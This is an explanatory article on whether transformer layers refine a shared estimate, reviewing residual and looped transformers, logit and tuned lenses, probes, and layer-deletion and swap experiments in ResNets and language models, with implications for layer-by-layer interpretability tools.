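# Transformers as iterative refiners, and what that means for interpretability tools that work layer by layer

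## Residual layers, looped layers and tools that work layer by layer

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token enters a stack of layers as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. Interpretability researchers study what the vectors contain between layers and what each layer does to them.

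Transformers are commonly described as iterative refiners, in which successive layers improve an existing estimate instead of replacing it with a new representation. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as a fundamental intuition of the field, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) built an interpretability tool on it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. How far the description holds is an open question. The answer matters for most interpretability tools, because researchers usually fit or apply them at one numbered layer, and especially for looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. The question became practical in September 2026, when *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) reported, following The Information, that OpenAI had used looping in part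 of a frontier model.

### One token through an ordinary transformer

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for the last token, "of". At this point the vector contains nothing about towers or Paris.

The first layer then makes two additions to the vector at each position. The first comes from attention, which computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mix of information from them. Only attention passes information between positions. The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Later layers repeat the two steps with their own parameters. In the example, attention in some layer has to bring information about the tower to the position of "of", where the model will make its prediction. *MicroLens* (2026),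 which presents a viewer for inspecting and editing these vectors, documents such a transfer at specific layers and calls it a "handoff".

The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Write h_l for the state that enters layer l, and F_l for everything that layer adds. The update, in the notation of Belrose and colleagues, is

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

The equation is simplified. F_l also depends on the states at earlier positions, because of attention. Most current models also give attention and the MLP a normalised copy of the state, meaning one rescaled to a standard size. A layer in these models computes u = h + Attn(norm(h)) and then u + MLP(norm(u)), so F_l is Attn(norm(h)) + MLP(norm(u)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the simplified form because it highlights that many components contribute additively to a common stream.

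After the last layer, L, the model normalises the state once more and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U, which has a column for each item in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2, over 250,000 in BLOOM). The products are scores, called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p = softmax(LN(h_(L+1)) W_U)

Applying the update equation repeatedly gives the final state as one long sum:

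h_(L+1) = h_1 + F_1(h_1) + F_2(h_2) + … + F_L(h_L)

Researchers can use this sum to divide a logit among the layers that contributed to it, a method called direct logit attribution. The division is exact only if they hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed, because that scale depends on the whole sum.

A network without residual connections computes h_(l+1) = G_l(h_l) instead. Its layers replace their input, so nothing in h_l survives unless G_l reproduces it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) draws this contrast and describes the residual stream as a shared memory to which layers add without completely overwriting it. The contrast is not strict, because any layer that replaces its input can be written in residual form, with F_l(h) = G_l(h) − h. A residual layer can therefore cancel its input and put something else in its place. But the residual form makes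 it easy to leave the state mostly unchanged, since F_l only has to be close to zero. One has to measure whether trained layers do this.

### The same layers run several times

A looped transformer keeps this picture and ties some of the F's together. Suppose that a model has a block of two layers and runs it eight times. Each complete pass through the block is a loop. The token goes through sixteen layer executions, or virtual layers, although the model stores only two sets of layer weights:

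F_1 = F_3 = F_5 = … = F_15, and F_2 = F_4 = F_6 = … = F_16

Virtual layer 5 is thus the first layer of the block in its third loop. The example and the term come from *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026). In general, layer j of a k-layer block, in loop t, is virtual layer (t − 1)k + j. *Inside the Loop* (2026), which studies looped models on a task of tracing steps through a permutation, numbers depth the same way, so "layer 8" of a model with four layers and eight loops is the end of loop 2.

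Many looped models repeat only a block of their layers. The layers before the block are called the prelude, and those after it are called the coda. Huginn-0125, an experimental language model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two prelude layers, a block of four and two coda layers (Raschka, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*). With eight loops it runs 2 + 4 × 8 + 2 = 36 virtual layers on eight sets of weights. The open-weight model Nanbeige4.2-3B has no prelude or coda and runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice, for 44 virtual layers. Commercial developers have begun to describe their own models in these terms. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Thinking Machines Lab on Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for every token, and the Chinese company Z.ai on GLM-5.4, its first looped model.

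Some designs also feed the encoded input into the block again at every loop, which is called input injection. If e is the output of the prelude, s_t the state after t loops and S the whole block, then

s_(t+1) = S(s_t, e)

In the models that Blayney and colleagues describe, a learned matrix combines the two vectors into one of the usual width before the first layer of the block runs. Huginn-0125's first state, s_0, is random, so it contains no estimate, and all information about the prompt arrives by injection. Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, has no prelude or injection, and its block starts from the token embeddings.

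Looping saves memory for weights, but not computation. Raschka points out that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. Looping also doesn't shrink the cache of attention data from earlier tokens, because the second pass applies the same weights to different states and so produces different data, which needs its own entries. When Nanbeige's developers made the two passes share one cache, the model performed worse.

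A looped transformer is recurrent over depth. It passes each token's vector through the same weights several times before producing an output at that position. Recurrent neural networks, an older family, are recurrent over tokens. They read one token at a time and carry a hidden state from each to the next, whereas a looped transformer still relies on attention to move information between tokens. When any of these language models generates text, it also goes through an outer cycle, adding each new token to the input for the next prediction. Some models use this outer cycle to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in words before an answer, while the loops over depth produce only vectors.

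### Tools at a numbered layer

A lens decodes an intermediate state into next-token probabilities. The simplest is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's final layer norm and unembedding directly to the state h_l after layer l, computing softmax(LN(h_l) W_U). This is equivalent to setting the remaining layers' additions to zero. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues first passes the state through a learned affine map, A_l h_l + b_l, with a separate matrix and offset for each layer.

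A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the state. *Inside the Loop* used a separate linear probe for every depth and every step of the task, fitted on 4,000 prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that individual directions will correspond to recognisable concepts. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) specifies the input as the residual stream of one token at a given layer. Researchers often train a separate autoencoder for each layer, independently of the others. *ReSAE* (2026) criticises this practice because each layer's state depends on the states before it.

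A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the state at a chosen layer to change the model's behaviour. In activation patching, researchers replace the state at one layer and position with the state from another prompt and measure the effect on the output.

Lenses, probes and autoencoders can show that a state contains information, but cannot on their own show that later layers use it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies the logit lens to looped models, acknowledges this limitation of its own readings and pairs them with interventions on the same states.

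The layer number matters because researchers fit the parameters of a tuned lens, probe or autoencoder to states from one depth, and those parameters may not suit states from another. Steering vectors also usually come from the states of a particular layer. The logit lens and activation patching need no fitting, but their results still depend on the depth where they are applied. In a looped model, the layer number is ambiguous. The second layer of the two-layer block above runs eight times, on eight different states, so a researcher has to decide whether to use the same tool for all eight or a separate tool for each.

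### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Talk of refinement tends to run together four claims about a stack of layers, each of which needs its own evidence.

- Shared space: one can read states at different depths in the same coordinates, exactly or after a simple linear correction. If a certain direction stands for "Paris" after layer 10, the same direction, or a linearly corrected version of it, stands for "Paris" after layer 20.
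- Small update: what a layer adds is small relative to the state it adds to, so that the length of F_l(h_l) is a small fraction of the length of h_l.
- Progress toward the output: each update lowers the loss (the model's error on the true next token) or brings the decoded prediction closer to the final one.
- Same function: different steps apply the same map to the state, so that F_l = F_m. Tied weights guarantee this for the same layer in different loops. They do not guarantee it for two different layers inside the block.

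The size of an update is a poor measure of progress. A layer that added an exact copy of its input would double the state, but the logit lens would give the same prediction before and after, because the normalisation removes the difference in length. A very small update can change the top prediction if two tokens have nearly equal scores. Updates can also look small only because the residual stream has grown. Blayney and colleagues found that, in one common design of untrained looped model without input injection, the stream kept growing until each new addition was negligible beside it. Successive states pointed in almost the same direction, which looked like convergence even though the stream was growing without limit.

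An ordinary transformer could have a shared space, small updates and steady progress without any two layers computing the same function. For example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 8 and should reach 10. Layer 1 adds a quarter of the remaining distance, layer 2 always adds 0.5, and layer 3 adds one eighteenth of whatever it receives. The state goes from 8 to 8.5, then 9, then 9.5. Every layer adds 0.5 here, but if each received 4, they would add 1.5, 0.5 and about 0.22. So smooth improvement in a prediction can't establish that the layers do the same thing, and testing that requires swapping layers or giving them inputs they would not normally receive.

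A looped model applies the same function in every loop by construction, but this does not guarantee the other properties. For example, suppose a block rotates a two-dimensional state by a quarter turn. Each update is about 1.4 times as long as the state, and after four loops the state is back where it began, no closer to any answer. A fixed readout that works on the starting state gives the wrong reading after one, two and three loops. A separate linear correction for each loop would fix these readings, but might not be enough for a nonlinear block. Trained models are less extreme, but Blayney and colleagues found a milder version of this in Ouro using the logit lens. In its later loops, the early layers move the state away from a form that decodes to the right answer, and the layers after them bring it back.

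## What it means for a layer to refine an estimate

The idea that layers refine an estimate is older than the transformer. It comes from research on image classifiers in 2016 and 2017, including two papers that define it formally. Both study residual networks (ResNets), which build up their state by addition, as transformers do, but use convolutions (small filters applied across the image) instead of attention. The counterpart of a transformer layer is the residual block, a few convolutional layers whose output the network adds to their input.

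### Layers as estimators of the same feature

Veit and colleagues found that a trained ResNet mostly keeps working when one block is deleted or several are shuffled. This was surprising on the usual view of deep learning in 2016, which held that each layer computes more abstract features than the one before, such as edges, then shapes, then objects. If so, removing a layer should ruin everything after it. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) offered an explanation based on stages. A ResNet changes the dimensions of its state at only a few points, and the blocks between two such points form a stage. (These stages are part of the architecture, unlike the stages of inference that researchers have proposed for language models.) Greff and colleagues suggest that all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features. The first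 block gives a rough estimate, the others improve it, and new features appear only at the next stage.

To make this precise, let a_i^k be the value of feature i after block k of a stage, and let A_i be the value towards which the feature is converging. Both depend on the image. The definition is that each a_i^k is an unbiased estimator of A_i:

E[a_i^k − A_i] = 0

Here E is the average over images. An early block may be far off on any single image, as long as its errors cancel over the whole dataset. Subtracting the condition for block k − 1 from the condition for block k removes A_i:

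E[a_i^k − a_i^(k−1)] = 0

The difference inside the brackets is the residual that block k added, so its mean is zero for every feature (E[F_i] = 0). Greff and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption, especially for networks with batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each feature using averages over many images.

Greff and colleagues tested the prediction by running 5,000 validation images through a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each block in the network's four stages, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the estimation error. In the first three stages, the mean error was close to zero and the standard deviation fell from block to block. The fourth stage, which has three blocks, didn't fit the prediction, because its blocks systematically underestimated the final values. They call this a probable weak link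 in the architecture. The last blocks before the classifier may instead do something other than estimate a fixed set of features, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Unbiasedness is a weak condition. Suppose that a feature should be +1 on half of the images and −1 on the other half. A block that outputs 0 for every image is unbiased, and so is a block that outputs exactly the wrong sign every time. On the other hand, a block that adds 5 to the feature on every image is biased, although the next block could subtract the 5 again and no information would be lost. (The offset b_l in the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues can correct a constant shift like this.)

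The falling standard deviation is better evidence of refinement, but it also has a less interesting explanation. Nobody can observe A_i, and the obvious substitute is the feature's value at the end of the stage. The error after block k is then the sum of all later additions with the sign reversed, and a sum of fewer terms usually varies less. Even a random walk tends to get closer to its own end point, so the fall would have to be steeper than a random walk's to count as refinement.

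Greff and colleagues also reproduce feature visualisations by Chu and colleagues. One shows the nine image patches that most activate a single filter after each of the three blocks in the first stage. After the first block, three of the patches were light sources and six were specular highlights (bright reflections on shiny surfaces). In later blocks, eight of the nine were highlights, so the filter had become more selective while still responding mainly to highlights.

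The same paper applies its definition to highway networks, an older relative of ResNets. A highway layer computes a new estimate H and mixes it with the old one, x, using a learned gate T between 0 and 1:

y = T·H + (1 − T)·x

The weights sum to one, so a fixed mix of two unbiased estimates is also unbiased, and the best gate minimizes its variance. If the two errors are independent, with variance 4 for the old estimate and 1 for the new, the best T is 0.8 and the mix has a variance of 0.8, lower than either estimate alone. A residual layer has no gate, so it can discard an old value only by subtracting it through F. In a small experiment, Greff and colleagues compared several kinds of layer inside a recurrent language model, where the layers helped turn spellings into word vectors. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 79.1 with gated layers, 91.3 with residual layers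 and 92.6 with a plain layer. They suggest that gating helped because the model needs to replace some features outright in this setting, depending on the word, while keeping others.

An ordinary transformer has the same width from the first layer to the last, so its architecture doesn't divide the layers into stages. Anyone applying Greff and colleagues' definition to a language model has to decide whether all the layers estimate one set of features or several sets in turn.

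### Layers as steps against the gradient

*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) defines refinement by its effect on the loss. The definition uses the gradient g, the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest from the current state and whose length is the rate of that rise. A small update F changes the loss by approximately the dot product F · g, which equals the length of F times the length of g times the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is negative, a small enough step along F lowers the loss.

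Write loss(h) for the loss that results when the network's final classifier reads the state h directly, skipping the remaining layers, as the logit lens does in a language model. If g_l is the gradient of this loss at h_l, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

loss(h_(l+1)) = loss(h_l + F_l(h_l)) ≈ loss(h_l) + F_l(h_l) · g_l

The error in the approximation grows with the square of the update's length. Applying the same step to every layer from i to the last layer, L, gives

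loss(h_(L+1)) ≈ loss(h_i) + F_i · g_i + F_(i+1) · g_(i+1) + … + F_L · g_L

Training lowers the left-hand side, and it can do this by making the dot products on the right negative. It therefore favours updates that point against the gradient. Each layer would then resemble a step of gradient descent, except that the step changes the state instead of the network's weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues define iterative inference as this movement down the loss surface.

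The derivation assumes small updates, so a negative cosine is evidence of progress only if the update is short enough. If an update has length 1, the gradient has length 0.5 and the cosine between them is −0.1, the first-order change in the loss is 1 × 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05. If the loss also curves upwards along the update, with a second derivative of 0.2, the second-order term is half the curvature times the squared length, ½ × 0.2 × 1² = 0.1. The loss then rises by 0.05, even though the update points in a helpful direction. If the same update is one fifth as long, the two terms shrink to −0.01 and 0.004, and the loss falls by 0.006. In this example, the loss falls for any update shorter than 0.5 and rises for any longer one.

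Jastrzębski and colleagues measured both quantities in four ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The deepest, ResNet-110, has 54 residual blocks in three stages. The average cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative for every block in all four networks, and more strongly negative in the later blocks, reaching about −0.1 in the last block of ResNet-110. Experiments on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, gave similar results.

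The size of the updates depended on the network's design. In the two networks with only one convolutional layer outside their residual blocks, the first few blocks made updates up to twice as long as the state itself, and later updates were much smaller. The other two networks had additional convolutional layers between stages, and their early blocks made less extreme changes. When one of the first blocks was removed from either of the first two networks, the network lost most of its accuracy, but removing a single later block usually had little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that a ResNet has to learn new representations, and does so mainly in the convolutions between stages if it has them, and otherwise in its first blocks. The later blocks then refine the result.

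They also looked at which images the last five blocks of ResNet-110 corrected. Many were borderline cases, where a change of less than 10% in probability would make the classification right or wrong. Improving the predictions for these images raised the loss on images that the network already classified correctly. The overall loss fell at every block on the training set, but on the test set it rose after the last one. So even in the network that the theory describes best, the final update didn't improve predictions on unseen images by this measure.

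### Gradient alignment in language models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model, using about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, though its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. They also generated random vectors with about 8.4 million entries, as many as the update for a whole text sequence. Nearly all of the measured cosines were below −0.0006, compared with only 5% of the cosines between random vectors.

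This shows that updates tilt slightly but very consistently against the gradient. With a cosine of −0.05, the part of an update that lies along the gradient accounts for 0.05², or 0.25%, of its squared length. The rest has no first-order effect on the loss, although some of it may carry information that later layers need. Random vectors are also a weak baseline, because trained networks concentrate much of their activity in relatively few directions, so two unrelated vectors from the same model can have a cosine far above the random level. A stricter control would pair each gradient with an update from a different text.

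Cosines are low partly because the gradient depends on the token that actually comes next, which the model can't see. Suppose two continuations of a sentence are equally likely and the decoded prediction already gives each of them 50%. A gradient step would raise the score of whichever one occurs and lower the other's, so the two cases call for opposite updates. No single update can suit both, even though the prediction is already as good as it can be. A cosine near zero is therefore not a sign that a layer is doing poorly.

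The 2023 test on Pythia still appears to be the most direct one in a language model. More recent studies have measured related quantities. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) uses the dot product of gradient and update to score the importance of blocks in vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. But it averages absolute values, so a block that reliably raises the loss can score as high as one that reliably lowers it.

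*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested how accurate first-order predictions are in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. It shrank the state of one token at one layer and compared the resulting change in the answer's log probability with the gradient's prediction. Across eight worked solutions to school mathematics problems, the median change was within about 10% of the prediction, counting only the quarter of token-layer pairs that affected the answer most. This is encouraging for gradient-based arguments, but shrinking a state is a different intervention from adding a layer's own update, and a median can hide large errors.

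*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies LLaDA-8B, a model that starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over many rounds. It reports that each layer's update tends to point towards the state after the last layer. This test resembles the gradient test but is much easier to pass, because the remaining path to the final state includes the update itself. For example, if sixteen updates remain, all of equal length and at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of 1/√16 = 0.25 with their sum, which is the remaining path.

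Their decoding results are stronger evidence of progress. When they applied the model's own output head to intermediate states, the predictions agreed more and more with the final text in the later layers. They also describe the path through the layers as smooth, because the states before and after a layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.93. But an update that turns a state by that angle must be at least 37% as long as the state, so a path that is smooth in this sense can still include sizable updates. Most of these measurements come from only ten mathematics problems.

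*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that, in ordinary language models, the size of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream stays fairly constant through the first half of the network and drops sharply around the middle. After the first layer, most updates in the first half also point partly against the existing state, so they erase some of it. The smaller changes in later layers resemble the pattern that Jastrzębski and colleagues found in ResNets. The erasure is harder to reconcile with the idea that layers preserve a set of features, unless they mostly erase error.

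### Whether this says more than that training lowers the loss

The gradient account adds little as a derivation, because training minimises the loss only at the output, and the changes from one depth to the next always add up to the total change. A network whose decoded loss goes 4, 5, 6, 1 ends as well as one that goes 4, 3, 2, 1, and ordinary training doesn't directly favour either. The Taylor expansion gives a reason to expect the dot products to have a negative sum, but doesn't show that each must be negative. In Ouro, the looped model, early layers of later loops move the state away from the right answer, so a trained model can take a less direct route. The negative average that the two studies found at every layer is therefore an empirical result that the argument doesn't establish.

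How much the measured cosines add to the derivation depends on which gradient the researchers used. The derivation assumes that the classifier reads the intermediate state directly. Training software normally uses backpropagation to compute a different gradient, which accounts for everything the remaining layers will do to the state. In most of these ResNets, the states of earlier stages have the wrong dimensions for the classifier, so cosines for those blocks can only come from backpropagation.

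Even a useful layer may show no alignment with the backpropagated gradient. If a layer's output pointed, on average, against the gradient taken just after the layer, making the output slightly larger would lower the average loss. Training can do that by scaling up the layer's last weights, and it would continue until the average dot product was about zero. In a fully trained network, a negative average must come from something else, such as a penalty on large weights or a gradient taken before the layer instead of after it. Average cosines are less constrained than average dot products, because texts with tiny gradients count as much as texts with large ones. Still, a negative cosine with the backpropagated gradient is weaker evidence of step-by-step progress than a falling decoded loss.

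In *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training*, Huan and Yuan (2026) make the backpropagated version rigorous for a simplified transformer. They treat depth as time and each layer's weights as controls that steer the state, then derive a condition that the best controls must meet. The condition involves a second vector, the adjoint, which plays the role of the backpropagated gradient. The adjoint is computed backwards through the layers, starting at the output, where it contains the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Because the same weights are used for every text, the condition applies to an average over texts. It describes optimal training at each depth, but doesn't imply that predictions decoded at intermediate layers must improve with depth.

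*YuriiFormer* (2026) makes a different claim that is easy to confuse with this one. It interprets attention and MLP layers as gradient steps on two energy functions, one for the interactions between tokens and one for each token separately. A layer can compute such a step from the states alone, whereas the gradient of the training loss depends on the correct answer. A step that lowers these energies doesn't necessarily improve the prediction.

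The two ResNet papers' definitions also differ from each other, although later work often cites them together. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), for example, cites both in support of a single "iterative inference hypothesis". A layer that adds the same vector to every state, raising the score of common words such as "the", could lower the loss, but its residual has a nonzero mean, so it fails the test of Greff and colleagues. A layer that reduces the noise in features that no later computation uses could pass that test and leave the loss unchanged. Greff and colleagues' definition is mainly about a shared space, and the other is about progress toward the output when updates are small. Neither requires different layers to compute the same function.

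### Running the same block again

Jastrzębski and colleagues say a truly iterative procedure must apply the same function at each step, and they tested this requirement in two ways. They first took a trained ResNet-110 and ran its last block 20 extra times, which made the activations explode. When they scaled down the block's output, the activations stayed in a normal range and the output's cosine with the gradient remained negative at every extra step. Loss on the training set fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, and accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. There were only about 51 such images, so the gain is roughly five images out of the 10,000 in the test set, and loss on the whole test set increased. The experiment shows that extra runs of one late block can further reduce training loss if its output is rescaled, but it doesn't show that the block computes the same thing as its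 neighbours.

Repetition makes the state grow because the same function, applied to similar states, tends to produce similar updates. *Loop-μP* (2026) measured this in looped transformers trained with four loops. Over the first three loops, successive additions to the residual stream had cosine similarities between 0.60 and 0.70. If three additions of length 1 all had pairwise similarities of 0.65, their sum would have a length of about 2.6, compared with 1.7 if they were at right angles. In transformers without shared weights, the similarity between two layers' additions faded with the distance between them. In the looped models, the last loop's addition was nearly unrelated to the earlier ones or even opposed to them, so identical weights can produce quite different updates once the state has changed enough.

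*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeats a range of layers in a pretrained language model without further training. It uses interpolation to keep the repeated states close to the ones the model would normally produce.

In their second test, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 in which all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage shared the same weights, which cut the number of parameters by about two thirds. With sharing alone, the network fitted the training data less well than an unshared ResNet-110, and it was less accurate on validation images than ResNet-38, an ordinary network with about as many parameters. Activations and gradients had already exploded at the start of training. To prevent this, the researchers gave each block its own batch normalisation, with separate statistics, scales and offsets, and set the initial scales to 0.1.

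| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, unshared | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| ResNet-110, shared | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| ResNet-182, shared | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| ResNet-110, unshared | 1.74 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the shared ResNet-110 did better than the ordinary network of equal size but worse than the unshared ResNet-110. On CIFAR-100, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network and more than two percentage points worse than the unshared one. Adding more shared steps helped on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. Giving each block its own weights evidently helped. The repaired network also no longer applies exactly the same function at every step, because each step rescales and shifts the features differently.

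Sharing weights across layers worked better in a recent experiment with transformers for tabular data, which classify the rows of a table using labelled examples. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a single layer in a loop, and it performed comparably to a six-layer model while using 20% as many parameters. Yet they found that ordinary tabular models are more sensitive to swapping layers than language models are. The looped model shows that repeating one function is enough for the task, but not whether the six separate layers had learned anything like that function.

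## What happens when layers are deleted, swapped or repeated

To study the individual layers of a trained network, researchers remove a layer, swap two neighbouring layers or run one layer several times, without changing any weights, and measure how much the predictions change. If the layers refine a shared estimate, many of these edits should change the predictions only slightly. Several other explanations predict the same result, so it is only weak evidence for refinement.

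### What each intervention tests

Deleting layer l removes its addition, so layer l + 1 receives h_l instead of h_l + F_l(h_l). If the predictions barely change, the later layers can work with a state from one step earlier and do not depend heavily on anything that only layer l supplied.

Swapping layers l and l + 1 keeps both additions but computes them in the opposite order. Starting from the same state h, the two orders give

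normal: h + F_l(h) + F_(l+1)(h + F_l(h))

swapped: h + F_(l+1)(h) + F_l(h + F_(l+1)(h))

Swapping two adjacent layers leaves the output unchanged if neither layer's addition depends on the other's, or if both layers compute the same function. A harmless swap therefore shows that order doesn't matter for this pair, but it doesn't show whether the layers do identical or unrelated work.

Repeating layer l applies it to its own output, giving h + F_l(h) + F_l(h + F_l(h)). A layer that corrects an error might correct more of it on the second run, whereas a layer that adds a fixed piece of information would add it twice.

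The one-number model from the first section shows that swapping or repeating layers can do little or no damage even when the layers compute different functions, so a single result of this kind proves little. The model's three layers take the state from 8 to 9.5. Deleting the second layer lowers the final state to about 8.97, while swapping the first two lowers it to about 9.37, which is about a quarter of the damage. Replacing all three layers with copies of the second, which always adds 0.5, still gives exactly 9.5.

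### Deleting and shuffling blocks in image networks

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained two networks on CIFAR-10: a 110-layer ResNet with 54 residual blocks, and a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without residual connections. They then removed one layer or block at a time. Removing any layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, 10% for ten classes. Removing a block from the ResNet hardly changed its accuracy, except for a modest effect when the block was one of the few that shrink the image. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

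Part of this contrast follows from the architecture. Nothing in VGG's design keeps a layer's output close to its input, so deleting a layer gives the next one a kind of input it never received in training. A ResNet block's output contains its input, so deleting the block gives the next one something more familiar. The experiment shows that a trained ResNet can do without most of its individual additions, but not that those additions are corrections to an estimate.

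Veit and colleagues also removed several randomly chosen blocks at once. The error rose smoothly with the number removed, from 6.1% for the intact network to about 20% with ten blocks missing. That is roughly three times as many mistakes, though they describe the drop in performance up to that point as slight. With twenty blocks missing, performance fell severely. When they instead swapped random pairs of blocks with matching dimensions, the error again rose smoothly with the number of swaps.

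To explain this, they expand the network into paths. Two blocks applied to an input y_0 give

y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))

In a ResNet with two blocks, information can pass through both blocks, either one, or neither, which makes four paths. A ResNet with n blocks has 2^n paths, and deleting a block leaves half of them intact. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it. Veit and colleagues compare the ResNet to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, so losing one member has little effect.

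Veit and colleagues also argue that the paths that matter are short. In the 54-block network, more than 95% of all paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient that reaches the input along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with the path's length, so almost all of the training signal comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. To check that longer paths were unnecessary, they trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full model's 6.1%.

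Short paths are also more likely to survive deletion. A path survives only if it avoids every deleted block, so if d of n blocks are deleted, the fraction of paths of length x that survive is C(n − d, x) / C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. With ten of 54 blocks deleted, about 34% of paths of length 5 survive, 10% of those of length 10, and 1.5% of those of length 17. At length 27, the network's average, about 0.04% survive.

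The paths are not independent predictors, though. The term f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0)) splits into f_2(y_0) + f_2(f_1(y_0)) only if f_2 is linear, and real blocks are not. The path count is exact for gradients. The derivative of the whole network is a product of factors (I + J_i), one for each of the n blocks, and multiplying it out gives 2^n terms. Here I is the identity matrix and J_i is the derivative of what block i adds. For the network's outputs, the ensemble is an analogy, and Veit and colleagues acknowledge that ResNets are not strict ensembles.

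*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers a different kind of support by testing networks that run several residual functions in parallel in each block. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% for a standard 110-layer ResNet with about as many parameters. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block did worse, at 7.37%. A fairly shallow network with parallel branches can therefore match a deep one, but this doesn't show that the deep network had learned to work the same way.

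### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the single-deletion test on Pythia 6.9B, replacing each of its 32 layers in turn with an identity function, which passes the state on unchanged. Only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other raised the model's perplexity by an amount they call nearly imperceptible. They consider the earlier ResNet results strong support for the view that adjacent layers encode similar representations in a shared space.

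Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a larger set of experiments in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. The current version of the paper covers five model families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), but its main comparison of deletions and swaps uses four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers ran the models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they first swapped the two layers, for example running 1-2-4-3-5. They then deleted the layer that had moved later, leaving 1-2-4-5, so that the two results would be comparable.

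These experiments deleted a layer by zero ablation, which sets the layer's output to zero. This removes both the information that the layer computes from the text and any constant vector that it adds to every state. The constant carries no information about the text, but later layers may rely on it. Belrose and colleagues make this point about their own interventions, which replace the removed values with averages instead of zeros. Zero ablation can therefore overstate the importance of the information a layer contributes.

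*Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., NeurIPS 2025) reports that the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions without any fine-tuning after a change to one layer or pair of layers. The paper's plots show how often the altered model's most likely token matches the intact model's, whether or not that token is correct. The top prediction therefore changed for 5–28% of tokens, which is noticeable in a long text even if the text remains fluent.

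The range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The altered models spread their probability over very many tokens instead of concentrating it on one. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, so without it every later layer receives states unlike those in training. Swapping the last two layers was similarly damaging in some models, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. The middle layers were robust to both interventions, and swapping them did less harm than deleting them. Results on three benchmarks followed a similar pattern. Lad and colleagues take this variation with depth as one sign that inference proceeds in four stages.

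An appendix to Lad and colleagues' paper comes closer to testing whether neighbouring layers compute the same function. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, they ran layer l + 1 before layer l, so that it received roughly the input layer l would normally receive. They then used cosine similarity to compare its output with layer l's usual output. After the early layers and up to about the midpoint, an MLP that had been moved earlier produced output closer to that of the MLP it displaced than to its own usual output. Beyond the midpoint, the moved MLPs produced much the same output as before, and it was nearly orthogonal to that of the MLPs they displaced.

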